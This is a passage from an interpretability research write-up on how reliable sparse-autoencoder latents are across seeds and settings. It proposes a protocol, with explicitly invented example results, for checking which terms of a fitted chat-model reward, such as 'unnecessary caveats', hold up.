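Researchers can state some findings without requiring the same latent to reappear. In *PHYSSAE*, Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) did this for networks trained to solve physics equations, such as those for heat flow. They studied six kinds of equation, with three networks for each and three SAEs for each network, all from different seeds. For each physical quantity, such as the steepness of a shock wave, they found the latent in each SAE that tracked it best. They calculated the quantities from independent solutions rather than from the network's own output.

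They then subtracted that latent's contribution from the network's activation. The resulting changes in the solution were 1.2 to 4.2 times more concentrated in space than those from removing components found by two standard statistical methods. This finding is about whichever latent best tracks a quantity in a given SAE, so it could hold for every seed even if no two SAEs shared a latent.

Picking the best of 512 latents will produce some high correlations by chance, so Patil and colleagues also compared the chosen latents with shuffled quantities and random latents. The correlations were far above chance. The chosen latents also produced more local changes than random latents did, but the difference ranged from substantial to very small.

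An investigator could state a goal in the same form. The claim would be that in any one of the dictionaries, the latents that track caveats together add about 2 to the reward, instead of "latent 12 has a weight of 2". This requires examples with and without caveats, labelled independently of the SAE. The claim then depends less on the dictionary, but the investigator has to think of caveats first, which gives up the main advantage of latents over a list drawn up by hand.

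### A protocol for one fitted goal

Suppose an investigator has a scorecard of 22 terms for a chat model, including "unnecessary caveats" and "legal disclaimers", and wants to know which parts to believe. The following protocol combines the tests. Its sizes and thresholds are reasonable choices, not established standards, and the investigator should set them before seeing the results.

1. Set aside some topics entirely, along with reworded versions of some answers. Fit a linear reward to the raw activations for the remaining data, and a simple baseline to the length, format and words of the answers.
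2. Train ten SAEs with 16,384 latents from different seeds, with the training text in a different order each time. Train three more at each of two other sizes (4,096 and 65,536) and three at each of two other sparsity levels. Add three with fixed random decoder directions as controls.
3. For each SAE, project the raw reward's direction onto the latents. Also fit the weights freely, with the same penalty each time. If the two methods give different predictions, the free fit probably depends on the penalty.
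4. Match each of the 22 terms with latents in the other SAEs, and calculate the error in its contribution to the reward. Test each name on independently labelled examples, including rare kinds that another latent might have absorbed.
5. Find 200 new choices on which the refits disagree most with each other or with the raw reward, and see what the chat model does.

Using ten seeds rather than five makes an unreliable term less likely to pass by chance. With five seeds, a latent that reappears in half of all runs would match in all four other runs 6 per cent of the time, so if all 22 terms were this unreliable, one or two would still look perfectly stable. With ten seeds, the chance falls to 0.2 per cent per term. The protocol needs 25 SAEs in total. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one A100 graphics processor for each of theirs, so the total would be about 300 processor-hours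 for a model of similar size.

The results might look like this:

| Check | Invented result | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the raw reward on held-out answers | 0.97 to 0.99 for trained SAEs, 0.85 for random directions | The values |
| "Unnecessary caveats" | Contribution error below 0.25 in all 9 other seeds and all 12 SAEs with other settings; name holds for rare caveats | This term |
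| "Legal disclaimers" | Passes in 3 of 9 other seeds; weight ranges from −0.1 to 0.4 | No claim about this term |
| The 200 new choices | 80% correct, against 62% for the text baseline | The predictions |

The investigator could then report that the model likes or dislikes unnecessary caveats, depending on the sign of the weight, and remove legal disclaimers from the scorecard. A term has to reappear when the dictionary's size, sparsity or seed changes. With 200 new choices, the standard error is about three percentage points, so the result is precise enough to matter.

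If the values hold up but most terms fail, the investigator can still publish the reward's direction and its scores for example answers, but should not publish the list of terms. If the predictions also succeed, the reward can help forecast behaviour, but a safety team can't use it to identify which concept to train against.

If the terms are stable but the predictions fail, the scorecard may be missing a term, or the model's preferences may have changed with the situation, as Gemma's did under the "evil" persona. Refitting the raw reward in the new situation would help distinguish these explanations. If the reward's direction stays the same, the missing term is probably in the reconstruction error.

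If the raw reward predicted the model's choices much better than any of the 22 trained SAEs did, the SAEs would probably all be missing the same thing, so close agreement among them would not be reassuring.
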